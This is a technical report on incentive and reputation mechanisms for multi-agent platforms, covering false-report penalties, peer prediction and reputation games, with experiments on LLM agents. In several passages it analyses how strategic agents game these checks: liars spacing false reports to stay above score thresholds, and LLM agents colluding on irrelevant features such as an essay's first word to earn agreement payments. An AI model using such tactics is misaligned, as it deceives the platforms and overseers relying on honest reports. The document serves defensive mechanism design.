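| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 2.76 | 4 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire had the lowest result (trained bad agents in *chatbot*) and the highest in any setting with prompted agents. It also had the best average, but all five settings where it came first were ones where the prompt hinted at abusing the reports or ordered it. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to a designer who does not know what kind of bad agent to expect, because its worst result is well above chance. EscRepVote also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings.

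Many of the differences between rules may be noise. Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four seeds and otherwise the same setup while testing other values of k. The result for trained agents in *social* changed from 2.76 to 3.40, and the result for agents with the aggressive prompt in *chatbot* changed from 3.93 to 3.13. A k of 3 did best in six of nine settings.

The tests show how well each rule filters reports, but they give little evidence about whether it deters lying. The agents saw a list of banned members, but the platform never told them who had reported whom or whose reports the verifier had checked. Their instructions described only one effect of a report, that its target might be banned. So an agent in these runs had no way to learn that false reports would reduce its influence.

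Whether such a penalty would deter language-model agents is uncertain. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting players punish one another slightly reduced contributions to a common pot among models of every size, though it raises them among people. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a run with the opposite result, in which contributions rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there with punishment, but fell from 46% to zero over five rounds without it.

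Penalties for false reports can also deter true ones. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 language-model agents, to which they gradually added 16 that always cheated. Under one mechanism, a complaint cost 1 to file, and a false complaint cost another 2. A guilty trader paid 5, and 3 of that went to the victim. Ng and Shen report that the fee and the fine discouraged complaints, so cheats rarely faced a penalty. Honest agents ended with a total benefit of 852, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk to one another. The best mechanism used a neutral party to carry out both sides of any trade that the two traders handed over to it. It needed no accusations and gave honest agents a total benefit of 1,556. Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once.

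### An honest reporter that is sometimes wrong

Good agents also file mistaken reports. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues observe that in open systems such as Wikipedia, whether someone has broken a norm is a matter of judgement, and agents may legitimately disagree about borderline cases. Ye and Steinhardt's experiments give an idea of how common mistakes are. They used GPT-5 mini, a far more capable model than the verifier, to label violators. A stronger judge cleared 3–12% of the agents that GPT-5 mini had flagged, and GPT-5 mini missed 20–24% of the agents that the stronger judge flagged.

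Backfire's results are the study's main evidence on accidental error. In *social* with the aggressive prompt, Backfire removed about the same share of violators as EscRepVote by the end but about twice the share of compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to good agents' mistakes and the verifier's errors. The measure may exaggerate the problem slightly because it classifies agents by whether they broke a norm. A false accuser that otherwise behaved well therefore counts as a compliant agent when removed, unless the judge treats the accusation as a violation.

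The study provides almost no evidence about agents that break a norm by accident. It labels an agent a violator for the whole run if the judge flags it in even one round, and all five rules punish violators with permanent removal. An agent that accidentally breaks a norm in 5% of rounds has a 54% chance of doing so at least once in 15 rounds, and removing it after that counts as a success.

EscRepVote is lenient towards honest reporters over 15 rounds, but its formula has a different effect over a longer period. Ye and Steinhardt did not examine this case, so the figures below are this report's own calculation, using their formulas. The calculation assumes that 5% of an honest agent's reports are mistaken, that the mistakes are evenly spaced, and that the verifier is always right. The last two rows show how many false reports a liar can make if it files its true reports first.

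| | RepVote | Fixed multiplier of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter's score after 100 verified reports | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Honest reporter's score after 400 verified reports | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Honest reporter's score in the long run | 0.95 | 0.86 | Approaches 0 |
| False reports a liar can fit into 100 without falling below 2/3 | 33 | 14 | 5 |
| False reports a liar can fit into 400 without falling below 2/3 | 133 | 57 | 10 |

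After 100 reports under EscRepVote, the honest agent has made five mistakes, the same as the number of lies the rule allows a careful liar. After 400 reports it has made 20, and its score is little more than half its starting value. The proof that no liar can maintain its score forever also applies to an honest agent that keeps making mistakes. The EXPONENTIAL score for audited workers has the same drawback.

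The honest agent's reports gradually lose influence. At a score of 0.38, it takes two reports to trigger a check instead of one, and after 10,000 verified reports it would take 28. The decline is much faster at higher error rates. The score first falls below its starting level after 800 reports if 2% are mistaken, 120 if 5% are, and 30 if 10% are.

Over 15 rounds, an agent that files one verified report per round and gets one wrong finishes with a score of 0.8, well above its starting score. So a test this short can't reveal the problem unless errors are frequent or agents file many reports per round.

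A 5% error rate may also be optimistic, because the score counts the verifier's mistakes against the reporter. If a reporter is always right but the verifier rejects one true report in ten, the reporter's score falls as if it had been wrong 10% of the time. This affects the most active reporters first, and the platform can afford to lose few of them. Ye and Steinhardt describe the reports in their simulations as voluntary and sparse, so many violations may go unreported. Halpern, Kash and Logan propose rewarding members for monitoring one another, funded by fees for using the system. Fines would be an unreliable source of funding, since an agent can leave and return under another name.

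### Forgetting, forgiveness and tolerated error rates

One remedy is to let old evidence fade. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the beta model assumes each agent succeeds with a fixed probability. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption by multiplying all earlier feedback by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, whenever new feedback arrives. With λ = 0.9, even an endless run of good feedback counts for at most ten items, so the score can't rise above 11/12. Buchegger and Le Boudec suggest setting the factor to 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of observations over which an agent's behaviour is likely to stay the same. They also let ratings fade while an agent is inactive, so an agent that everybody avoids eventually gets another chance.

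EscRepVote could discard old reports in a simpler way, by counting only a reporter's last 100 verified reports and allowing five rejections among them. An honest agent with a 5% error rate would exceed that limit by chance about 38% of the time. If the platform counted only the last 20 reports and allowed two rejections, the honest agent would exceed the limit only about 8% of the time. But a liar could then make one report in ten false forever, so protecting honest reporters this way gives up the square-root limit on lies.

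Letting scores fade also allows a liar to wait for its record to clear. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this alternation between good and bad behaviour, known as strategic oscillation, among the main weaknesses of decentralized reputation systems. A score that fades with time is more exposed than one that fades with each new report, because the liar doesn't have to do anything useful while it waits. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), scores fade with time towards a neutral starting point, and only new evidence from third parties can keep them away from it. Both good and bad reputations therefore expire unless others keep confirming them.

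A second remedy is to let confirmed reports cancel rejected ones, for example one rejection for every 15 confirmations. An honest agent with a 5% error rate files 19 correct reports for each mistake, so its count of rejected reports keeps returning to zero. An agent that lies in more than one report out of 16 accumulates rejections faster than it can cancel them, and the penalties escalate as before.

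Ng and Shen tested a forgiving rule in their market, but it penalized cheating in trades rather than false reports. A regulator looked at each agent's last five rounds and escalated from a warning through three levels of fines to a three-round suspension, then relaxed the penalty after two clean rounds. Honest agents gained 1,288 in total, compared with 1,209 without the mechanism. This is weak evidence for forgiving false reports, because the regulator saw every trade and did not depend on complaints.

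The third remedy is to decide in advance what error rate to tolerate. Buchegger and Le Boudec give the example of trusting a reporter as long as no more than a quarter of its reports conflict with what others have found. A fixed multiplier works similarly. With Ye and Steinhardt's starting values, an agent keeps a score above 2/3 if its share of rejected reports is below 1/(2k + 1), which is 14% for k = 3 and 9% for k = 5. An honest reporter with a 5% error rate stays within all of these limits. The harm a tolerated liar can do depends on the verifier. If one in seven of the liar's reports is false and the verifier wrongly confirms a tenth of those, the liar removes an innocent rival about once every 70 reports.

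All three remedies count only confirmed and rejected reports, so they give the same score to a liar and an honest agent whose reports fail equally often. Telling the two apart requires other information. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a platform could treat a report against a direct rival differently from one against a distant agent. A platform could also look at what kind of reports fail. Honest mistakes should often concern borderline cases, for which the verifier can answer 0.5, but the five rules count that answer the same as a clear rejection. If uncertain verdicts didn't count against the reporter, honest agents would no longer be penalized for many of their mistakes, but a liar could respond by accusing its rivals only of things that are hard to judge.

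## Paying for reports that agree with other members' reports

Audits, slashing and verified reports all need someone who can check whether an answer was right. Often nobody can, for example when customers rate a tradesman or several agents judge the quality of an essay. Peer prediction pays a member according to how its report relates to other members' reports on the same subject, without comparing any report with the truth.

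### The plumber

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of Alice, who hires a plumber, Bob. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones satisfy 15%. Alice is initially 80% sure that Bob is good, so she expects good work with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. After the job, a review site asks her how it went and compares her report with a report from another of Bob's customers, called the reference report. The site pays her $1.54 if both reports are positive, $2.62 if both are negative and nothing if they differ.

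Alice's own experience changes what she expects the other customer to say. If Bob did good work, she becomes 96% sure that he is good and puts the chance that the other customer was satisfied at 87%. If he did bad work, these figures fall to 32% and 39%. As long as the other customer tells the truth, Alice can expect the following payments:

| What Alice saw | If she reports good work | If she reports bad work |
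|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Telling the truth pays $1 more in both cases, so it is Alice's best reply to a truthful customer. If everyone reasons this way, truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium.

Two matching negative reports pay more than two matching positive ones because bad work is rarer. Suppose Alice had started out 90% sure that Bob was good. Even after seeing bad work, she would think there was a 54% chance that the other customer was satisfied. If both kinds of match paid the same, she would expect to earn more by reporting good work.

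The scheme also relies on Bob serving every customer equally well. Jurca and Faltings think this is reasonable for automated services, whose failures are mostly random. But an arbitrarily faulty service could fail a single customer and serve the rest well, and that customer's truthful complaint would earn nothing.

### Agreement without information

The scheme has lying equilibria as well as the truthful one. If all of Bob's customers report bad work whatever they saw, every report matches and each earns $2.62. If they all report good work, each earns $1.54. Truthful customers earn only $1.40 on average, because their experiences sometimes differ. In earlier work, Jurca and Faltings proved that every truthful payment scheme for yes-or-no reports with a single reference report has at least one lying equilibrium that pays more than truth-telling.

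Their remedy is to compare each report with at least four others and pay the most when all but one of those others agree with it. Truthful reports often include one that disagrees with the rest, because even good plumbers occasionally have an unhappy customer, whereas members who always give the same report never produce that disagreement.

For Bob, the site could pay $3.93 for a positive report if exactly three of the four others are positive, and $5.55 for a negative report if exactly one of the four is positive. Telling the truth would again earn $1 more than lying, and would average about $1.18. Customers who all gave the same report would earn nothing, but customers who all reported the opposite of what they saw would earn about $1.41. Payments that rule out every such arrangement are hard to find by hand, so Jurca and Faltings have a computer search for them.

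One faulty member can undo this simple version of the remedy. Suppose one of five customers always reports bad work. If the other four always report good work, each of them sees exactly one dissenter and earns $3.93 every time. If the other four instead report honestly, the faulty member also reduces each one's gain from truthfully reporting bad work from $1 to about 35 cents.

### When some of the others are faulty

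A simpler case shows how quickly faulty members reduce the gain from honesty. Each task is a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common. Two honest members see the same answer with probability q. The mechanism pays a member 1 when their report matches that of a randomly chosen peer.

If every peer is honest, a truthful report earns q on average and a false one earns 1 − q, so honesty gains

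q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

Now suppose that a fraction g of the peers answer at random. A random answer matches any report half the time, so it adds g/2 to the expected payment for both a truthful report and a false one. Only the honest peers make a difference, and the gain from honesty becomes

(1 − g)(2q − 1).

If the faulty peers instead report the opposite of what they see, a truthful report matches theirs with probability 1 − q, and a false one matches with probability q. The gain is then

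(1 − g)(2q − 1) − g(2q − 1) = (1 − 2g)(2q − 1).

This reaches zero when half the peers invert their answers. Beyond that point, lying pays better.

The incentive to do the work shrinks by the same factors. A member that skips the work and guesses matches an honest peer half the time, so working raises the probability of a match by q − 1/2, which is half of 2q − 1, or 0.3 when q = 0.8. If the work costs 0.1, as in the volunteer-computing example, the payment for a match must be at least 0.33. If a fifth of the peers answer at random, this minimum rises by a factor of 1.25, to 0.42. If that fifth inverts its answers instead, the minimum rises by a factor of 1.67, to 0.56.

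A member that always gives the same answer, as a broken program might, can weaken the incentive to be honest more than one that tries to be wrong by inverting its answers. Suppose a fifth of the peers always say "yes", the rest are honest, and an honest member sees "no". Reporting "no" matches an honest peer with probability 0.8, so it earns 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Reporting "yes" earns 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36. The gain from honesty is 0.28, compared with 0.36 when the faulty peers invert their answers and 0.6 when nobody is faulty. The gain disappears once 37.5% of peers always say "yes".

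### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

A mechanism called Correlated Agreement removes the reward for constant answers. It pays 1 if two members agree on the same task, and subtracts 1 if the first member's answer to a second task matches the other's answer to a third. Members who always say "yes" agree just as often on different tasks as on the same one, so they earn nothing on average. With q = 0.8, honest members earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per task. A peer that always says "yes" now affects an honest member's incentives exactly as a random peer does.

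Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, prove how many adversaries this mechanism can bear. In federated learning, users train models on their own data and share the models rather than the data. Liu and Wei pay each user according to how its model's labels compare with those of another user's model. Let e be the sum of the honest models' two error rates, one for each true answer, and let e* be the same sum for the best model anyone could build. If a fraction g of the users are adversaries, honest reporting stays best when

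(1 − g)/g > (1 − e*)/(1 − e).

If the honest models are as good as the best possible one, the right-hand side is 1, and the mechanism works as long as fewer than half the users are adversaries. This matches the limit for peers that invert their answers. But an adversary that knows more than the honest members can do more harm by inverting the right answer instead of its own guess. When q = 0.8, honest members are right about 89% of the time, and adversaries that know every right answer remove the incentive once they make up 44% of the members. If honest members are right 70% of the time, 29% is enough.

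The table shows the effect of each kind of faulty member for q = 0.8. The second and third columns show how much payments must rise to cover the same effort when a fifth of the peers are faulty. The last two columns show the share of faulty peers at which members no longer gain by reporting honestly.

| What the faulty peers do | Rise in payment: simple agreement | Rise in payment: Correlated Agreement | Limit: simple agreement | Limit: Correlated Agreement |
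|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | 1.25 times | 1.25 times | 100% | 100% |
| Always give the same answer | 2.14 times | 1.25 times | 37.5% | 100% |
| Invert what they see | 1.67 times | 1.67 times | 50% | 50% |
| Know the right answer and invert it | 1.85 times | 1.85 times | 44% | 44% |

Collusion among the adversaries doesn't change these figures, because each payment depends on one randomly chosen peer. But the theorem assumes that members' errors are independent given the true answer. This is doubtful for copies of a single language model, which may well make the same mistakes.

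Liu and Wei tested the mechanism with pairs of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the weaker classifier was right 62% of the time and the stronger one 77%. They replaced up to half of a classifier's labels with wrong ones and checked whether its score fell. For the test with 30% adversaries, the reference combined the peer's prediction for the original image, weighted 0.7, with its prediction for a deliberately distorted copy, weighted 0.3. Scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell as misreporting rose, but scores on CIFAR-10 fluctuated more.

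This is a mild test. The honest prediction has a weight of 0.7, so it may often decide the label on its own, whereas in a pool with 30% real adversaries, the entire reference would come from adversaries 30% of the time. The experiment also had no strategic members, since Liu and Wei set the rate of misreporting themselves.

Payments from Correlated Agreement can also serve as a reputation score. With q = 0.8 and a fifth of the pool inverting its answers, honest members earn about 0.18 per task, members that answer at random earn nothing, and inverters lose about 0.18. The score would quickly expose a member that is always wrong, but an arbitrarily faulty member can report honestly until the task it spoils.

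Error-prone members also earn less. When everyone else is right 89% of the time, a member that is right 60% of the time earns about 0.08 per task, which is below the 0.1 that the work costs. A strategic member this inaccurate would stop working, while a faithful one would keep working at a loss.

### Rowdy crowds

*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) studies pools in which some members are strategic and the rest are adversaries under a single controller. Every member answers every task. The payment depends on how much one member's answers reveal about another's. To calculate it, the mechanism records how often each pair of answers occurs, subtracts the frequency expected if the two members' answers were unrelated, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences.

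With q = 0.8, two honest members both say "yes" in 40% of tasks, both say "no" in 40%, and give each of the two disagreeing pairs of answers in 10%. If their answers were unrelated, each of the four pairs would occur in 25% of tasks. Each pair's frequency therefore differs from 25% by 0.15, and the payment is half the sum of these differences, or ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.3, the same as under Correlated Agreement.

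Schoenebeck and colleagues want truth-telling to be an equilibrium that pays at least as much as any other, up to a small error ε, and strictly more than reports that ignore the evidence. A simple version of their mechanism pairs each member with one random peer. They prove that, in a large pool with enough tasks, ε is at most about four times the share of adversaries. If honest members earn only 0.3, this bound exceeds their payment once adversaries exceed 7.5% of the pool. The bound may overstate the incentive to lie because it compares a truthful member's pay under one adversary strategy with a lying member's pay under another.

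Their second mechanism makes the error shrink towards zero as the number of tasks grows. To pay one member, it proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the tasks among the other members, so that each of them has a separate batch.
2. For each batch, it pairs the member's answers with those of the peer assigned to it.
3. A robust learning algorithm estimates how the member's answers relate to those of a typical honest peer, even though adversaries have corrupted some of the batches.
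4. The mechanism calculates the payment from this estimate.

Grouping the answers by peer helps because adversaries can corrupt only their own batches. If they could change the same number of answers anywhere in the data, the changes would be harder for the algorithm to detect.

The proof covers only pools in which fewer than one member in 900 is an adversary, because of the learning algorithm that Schoenebeck and colleagues use. A pool therefore needs more than 900 members before it can include one adversary. With 901 members and 100 tasks in each batch, every member would have to answer 90,000 tasks. Another version, for questions that have a true answer, allows at most one adversary in 2,700 members. A better learning algorithm would raise these limits without changing the rest of the mechanism.

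The 900-member result also assumes that every pair of honest members agrees equally often, which is false if some are error-prone. A designer could count the error-prone members as adversaries, but even a few would exceed the limit.

These payments give members an incentive to do the work, but they do not penalize a member that inverts every answer. Its reports predict other members' reports as well as honest ones do, so it earns the full 0.3, just as an honest member does. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing adversaries to future work.

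### Members that expect mistakes

Strategic members may know that some of their peers answer carelessly. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) assumes that each member answers at random with probability ε and otherwise maximizes its expected pay. The mechanism pays more for matching a peer's report when the shared answer is rare. If the designer expects 90% of answers to be "yes", a match on "yes" might pay 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and a match on "no" 1/0.1 = 10.

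Random answers then distort the incentives. With ε = 0.2, a member that says "no" earns an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 from matching random answers, compared with 0.11 for saying "yes". Radanovic and Faltings subtract these amounts from the payments, which leaves the original incentive to be honest, multiplied by 1 − ε.

To estimate ε, the mechanism can temporarily set the payments so that every strategic member gives the same answer. Radanovic and Faltings take the share of members that don't give that answer as the estimate. But on a yes-or-no question, half of the random reporters give the expected answer by chance, so the designer should double that share.

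The designer also may not know which payments make honesty worthwhile. In that case, the mechanism tries different payments on successive small groups and increasingly uses the ones that produce the most disagreement. With the wrong payments, strategic members all give the same answer, so more disagreement suggests more honesty. The number of dishonest reports grows only with the logarithm of the number of members, so a pool of a million produces about twice as many as a pool of a thousand.

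Radanovic and Faltings explicitly exclude adversaries. An adversary who controlled several members could make them disagree whenever the payments were wrong, causing the mechanism to keep using those payments.

### Members that learn by trial

The equilibrium results assume that members work out their best strategy in advance. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two members, Alice and Bob, who learn from experience instead. In each round, each sees a yes-or-no signal and can report it truthfully, report the opposite, always say "yes" or always say "no". The mechanism is a version of Correlated Agreement that subtracts agreement with the other member's previous-round report.

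A common standard for learning algorithms is "no regret", which means that in the long run the learner does no worse on average than if it had stuck to its best single option. Feng and colleagues prove that no mechanism that uses a fixed number of recent reports can guarantee honesty from learners that meet this standard. Two no-regret learners can follow a prearranged sequence of answers regardless of what they see.

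Feng and colleagues prove that if Alice and Bob choose according to the total each option would have earned so far, they end up either both telling the truth or both inverting. Always saying "yes" cannot build up a large total. If Bob says "yes" in one round, Alice gains a point for matching him, but she loses it in the next round, when the mechanism subtracts agreement with his previous report. The totals for truth-telling and inverting always add up to zero, so if one rises, the other falls. Once truth-telling is well ahead for both members, each reinforces the other's honesty. Distinguishing joint truth-telling from joint inverting requires outside information, such as which answer is more common.

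A revised version repairs a gap in the original theorem by requiring that, as one option pulls ahead, the probability of choosing any other falls fast enough. Without this condition, the probability of deviating still tends to zero, but Alice and Bob might keep deviating occasionally forever.

Feng and colleagues also ran 400 simulations of 800 rounds for each of several learning rules, but they state in the revised paper that these do not verify the theorem. The code generated signals that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, and the measure of convergence also counted pairs that had settled on an uninformative answer.

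Neither member in this model is faulty, but the payment rule determines how a faulty partner would affect what Alice learns. If Bob always says "yes", truth-telling earns Alice nothing after the first round, so she has no reason to learn it. If Bob inverts every answer, inverting hers earns her the largest total, so she learns to lie. In a larger pool where she met a random partner each round, and a fifth of the partners inverted their answers while the rest were honest, truth-telling would still earn her the most. But its average gain per round would be only 60% of what it would be if all her partners were honest, so she would learn more slowly.

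### Members that see more than they report

A language-model agent that grades an essay reads the whole text but may report only "high" or "low". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that an equilibrium that holds when members see only "high" or "low" can fail when they see more detail than they can report. In the paper's main example, each member's impression is a number, the sum of a part that all members share and an individual error. Both parts follow a standard bell curve centred on zero. The designer asks members to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1, and pays them when their reports match.

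A member with an impression of 0.11, just above the threshold of 0.1, puts the chance that a peer's impression is also above the threshold at only 48%, so it does better to report "low". Other members just above the threshold do the same, which raises the effective threshold to, say, 0.13. The same reasoning then applies to members just above 0.13, and the threshold keeps rising until everyone reports "low" whatever they read.

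Only a threshold of exactly zero avoids this drift, and a few faulty members are enough to move the threshold away from zero. If some members always report "low", a member with an impression just above zero expects fewer than half of its peers to report "high", so it switches to "low" and the drift begins.

Subtracting agreement on other tasks makes blind agreement unstable, and under some conditions the threshold settles at a finite value. But there is often only one such value, and the designer cannot choose it. Frongillo and colleagues recover some control by asking for three grades ("low", "medium" and "high") and then converting them to two.

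Their results are theoretical, and Liu and Wei tested only image classifiers, so neither study shows how language-model agents respond to payment for agreement. However, agents that read the same text can easily collude by basing their reports on an irrelevant feature, such as the first word of an essay. Frongillo and colleagues mention this as a known problem.

Suppose members report "high" whenever an essay's first word starts with a letter from A to M, as half the essays do. Two members using this rule always agree on the same essay but agree only half the time on different ones. Correlated Agreement therefore pays them 0.5 per task for almost no work, compared with 0.3 for honest members with q = 0.8. If honest grading costs 0.1 per essay, a strategic member does better by using the first-letter rule once more than a quarter of the pool uses it.

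## Cooperation in large populations with members who never cooperate

The presence of a member that ignores incentives, or even the possibility of one, can change how strategic members behave. Game theorists who study repeated interactions model such a member as a commitment type, a player that takes the same action every time regardless of what it earns. Faithful workers and always-wrong workers fit this description, but an arbitrarily faulty worker does not, because its behavior may change at any time.

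### How a small doubt keeps a strategic player honest

The idea comes from a puzzle about a chain with a shop in each of 100 towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 2 if the rival stays out, earns 0 if they share the market, and loses 1 if it starts a price war. The rival earns 0 by staying out, gains 0.5 by sharing the market, and loses 0.5 in a price war. In the last town, the chain has no reason to fight. The rival in the second-to-last town knows this, so it knows that a price war there would not deter the last rival. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters.

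David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in *Predation and Reputation* (1982), solved the puzzle by making the rivals slightly unsure about the chain. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the chain is a type that always fights. In Kreps and Wilson's version, no rival then enters any of the first 94 towns. A strategic chain would fight an early entrant, because sharing the market even once would prove that it is not the fighting type. The probability of a fighting type needed to deter a rival halves with each additional town left. It is 1/2 in the last town, 1/4 in the one before, and 1/128, or 0.8%, with seven towns left.

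*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) extended this to any patient player that meets a series of opponents who each play once. A small game from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows how the argument works. In it, the patient player is a service provider and the opponents are its clients.

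| | Client places a large order | Client places a small order |
|---|---|---|
| Provider works carefully | Provider 2, client 3 | Provider 0, client 2 |
| Provider works carelessly | Provider 3, client 0 | Provider 1, client 1 |

A provider always earns 1 more by working carelessly, so in a single round the provider is careless, the client places a small order, and each gets 1. A client prefers a large order only if it thinks the provider is more than 50% likely to work carefully.

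Now suppose that clients see all the provider's past work and initially assign probability p to the provider being a type that always works carefully. Let q be the confidence level below which a client places a small order.

1. A client that places a small order thinks careful work is at most q likely.
2. If the provider works carefully anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the next client's belief in the careful type by at least 1/q.
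3. A belief cannot exceed 1, so the number of doubting clients N must satisfy p/qᴺ ≤ 1, which means that N ≤ log p / log q.

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, this limit is 6.6, so at most six clients can doubt a provider that always works carefully. Even if p is one in a million, at most 19 can. The limit is more sensitive to how demanding the clients are. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.01, the provider may have to work carefully for 43 doubting clients.

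A strategic provider can always imitate the careful type, so in every equilibrium it earns at least as much as it would from six rounds at 0 followed by 2 in every later round. That averages 1.88 per round if a payment next round is worth 0.99 of one now, but only 1.06, barely better than careless work, if it is worth 0.9. This holds even if the provider isn't committed to careful work, as long as its clients can't rule out that it is. One faithful member in a hundred can therefore give the other ninety-nine a reason to behave the same way.

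### Clients who build a reputation for complaining

Clients can build reputations too. The payments for agreement in the previous section suit a provider that treats all its clients alike, but a barber or a delivery company chooses how much effort to make for each client. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) proposes a mechanism for clients who keep returning to such a provider. After each job, the provider may admit that it failed and refund the client. If it claims success and the client complains, one of them must be lying, so the provider's reputation falls and the client pays a small fine.

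In the best equilibrium, the provider always makes an effort and admits its accidental failures, because a cheated client would leave for good. The mechanism also has worse equilibria, in which clients may put up with occasional bad service because the only alternative provider charges more and complaining costs money, and the provider may take advantage of this.

A client can break this pattern by complaining every time, whatever the fine. The provider gradually comes to believe that this client will always report the truth, and stops cheating it. If this takes six complaints, each with a fine of 0.2, the client pays 1.2 in fines, plus whatever it loses from bad service in the meantime. The client will keep complaining if it would lose more by tolerating the cheating. Jurca and Faltings use this comparison to derive an upper limit on the number of false reports the mechanism can record in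 any equilibrium. A higher fine raises the limit because it makes a reputation for honesty more expensive to build.

A malicious client may be willing to pay the fine if a false complaint hurts the provider. Jurca and Faltings give only initial estimates of the damage such clients can do.

### Why reputations fade when clients see only results

In the earlier game, clients could see whether the provider worked carefully. Real clients often see only the result, which also depends on luck. Suppose careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 50%. Cripps and colleagues show that the provider then cannot keep its reputation forever.

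Their theorem makes three assumptions. Every result must be possible whatever the provider does, a long enough record must reveal how the provider works, and careful work must not be an equilibrium of the single-round game. Under these assumptions, in every Nash equilibrium, the clients of a strategic provider eventually become practically certain that it is strategic.

Suppose clients have come to expect a strategic provider to work carefully 99% of the time. A bad result then has a probability of 10.4% if the provider is strategic and 10% if it is the careful type. If clients think the two types equally likely, a bad result lowers their belief that the provider is the careful type only from 50% to 49%. Because a careless job does so little damage to its reputation, a strategic provider will be careless more often than clients expect, and they will eventually be able to tell from its record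 that it is strategic. If clients can see the work itself, however, a single careless job exposes the provider, and this threat can keep it careful indefinitely.

A patient provider can still earn a high payoff despite this result. In this example, a strategic provider whose clients know that it is strategic can average at most 1.75 per round. If there is some initial chance that it is the careful type, a sufficiently patient provider averages nearly 2, even though clients see only results. But this average gives most weight to the early rounds. However patient the provider is, clients' belief that it is careful eventually falls so low that only a more patient provider would keep protecting its reputation, so clients who arrive late may get careless work every time.

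Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing clients' uncertainty about the provider, such as the possibility that its type will change. That possibility would also give clients a reason to weight recent results more heavily, as the fading scores described earlier do.

### When the wish to look honest destroys trade

Fear of looking like a bad type can make an honest player act worse. The standard example comes from *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), and *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) describes it in detail. A motorist brings a car to a mechanic, who can see whether it needs a new engine or only a tune-up. The two are equally likely. The mechanic and the motorist each gain u from the right repair and lose w from the wrong one, where w > u, and each gets 0 if the motorist stays away. Later motorists see which repairs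 the mechanic made but not which ones the cars needed.

This mechanic wants exactly what its customers want. If they were sure of that, it would always make the right repair and every motorist would come. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is a bad type that replaces every engine. With u = 1 and w = 2, the trouble develops as follows:

1. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Motorists stay away once they are more than two-thirds sure of this, which takes eight replacements in a row.
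2. After seven in a row, suppose the next car also needs an engine. Replacing it earns the mechanic 1 now and nothing afterwards. A tune-up costs it 2 now but proves that it isn't the bad type, and it can then earn 1 in every later round. The tune-up pays better if a payment next round is worth more than 0.75 of one now.
3. The eighth motorist expects a tune-up whatever the car needs, and therefore stays away. Seven replacements are now enough to end the business, so the mechanic faces the same temptation after six.
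4. The argument repeats back to the first motorist, who stays away too.

As the mechanic becomes more patient, the most it can earn in any equilibrium falls towards zero. Patience has the opposite effect for the provider with the careful type.

Ely and colleagues find that this can happen when clients can refuse to take part, which hides what the long-lived player would have done, and when every action that would attract clients sometimes looks like the work of a bad type. Telling motorists whether the repair worked doesn't help unless that information is perfectly accurate. A large enough chance that the mechanic is committed to honesty does help, because motorists then keep coming.

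Ely and Välimäki show that trade can also survive when the customers themselves plan ahead. A motorist who expects to return may accept some risk now to learn about the mechanic. But a lasting relationship does not fully solve the problem. In *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) study a principal who decides how long to keep using an expert of unknown ability. They find that reputational incentives can still be exceedingly strong unless both sides coordinate on very inefficient behaviour.

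The mechanic's problem could also arise for an agent that reports violations. If a platform distrusts agents that make many accusations, an honest agent that has just seen several real violations may not report the next one.

### Contagion among strangers

Reputation is harder to use in a population whose members don't know whom they are meeting. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation is still possible in such a population. In his model, members meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nobody can recognize a partner or see what happened in other pairs.

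Each member cooperates until a partner defects, and defects against everyone after that. A single defection therefore spreads, on average reaching about half of a population of 100 in six rounds and nearly all of it in nine. A patient member doesn't defect first, because nearly every partner it met would soon defect too.

Members must also be willing to defect after being cheated, even though continuing to cooperate could slow the spread of defection. Kandori's equilibrium therefore requires that cooperating with a defector lower a member's payoff enough that cheated members prefer to defect.

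The arrangement cannot withstand a single member that always defects, or even one that defects once by mistake. In 1994, Glenn Ellison partly fixed this weakness by adding a random public signal that everyone sees. When the signal occasionally appears, the whole population returns to cooperation. A designer can set how often it appears so that punishment lasts just long enough to deter cheating. The population then recovers from a mistake, and the equilibrium no longer requires an extra loss from cooperating with a defector.

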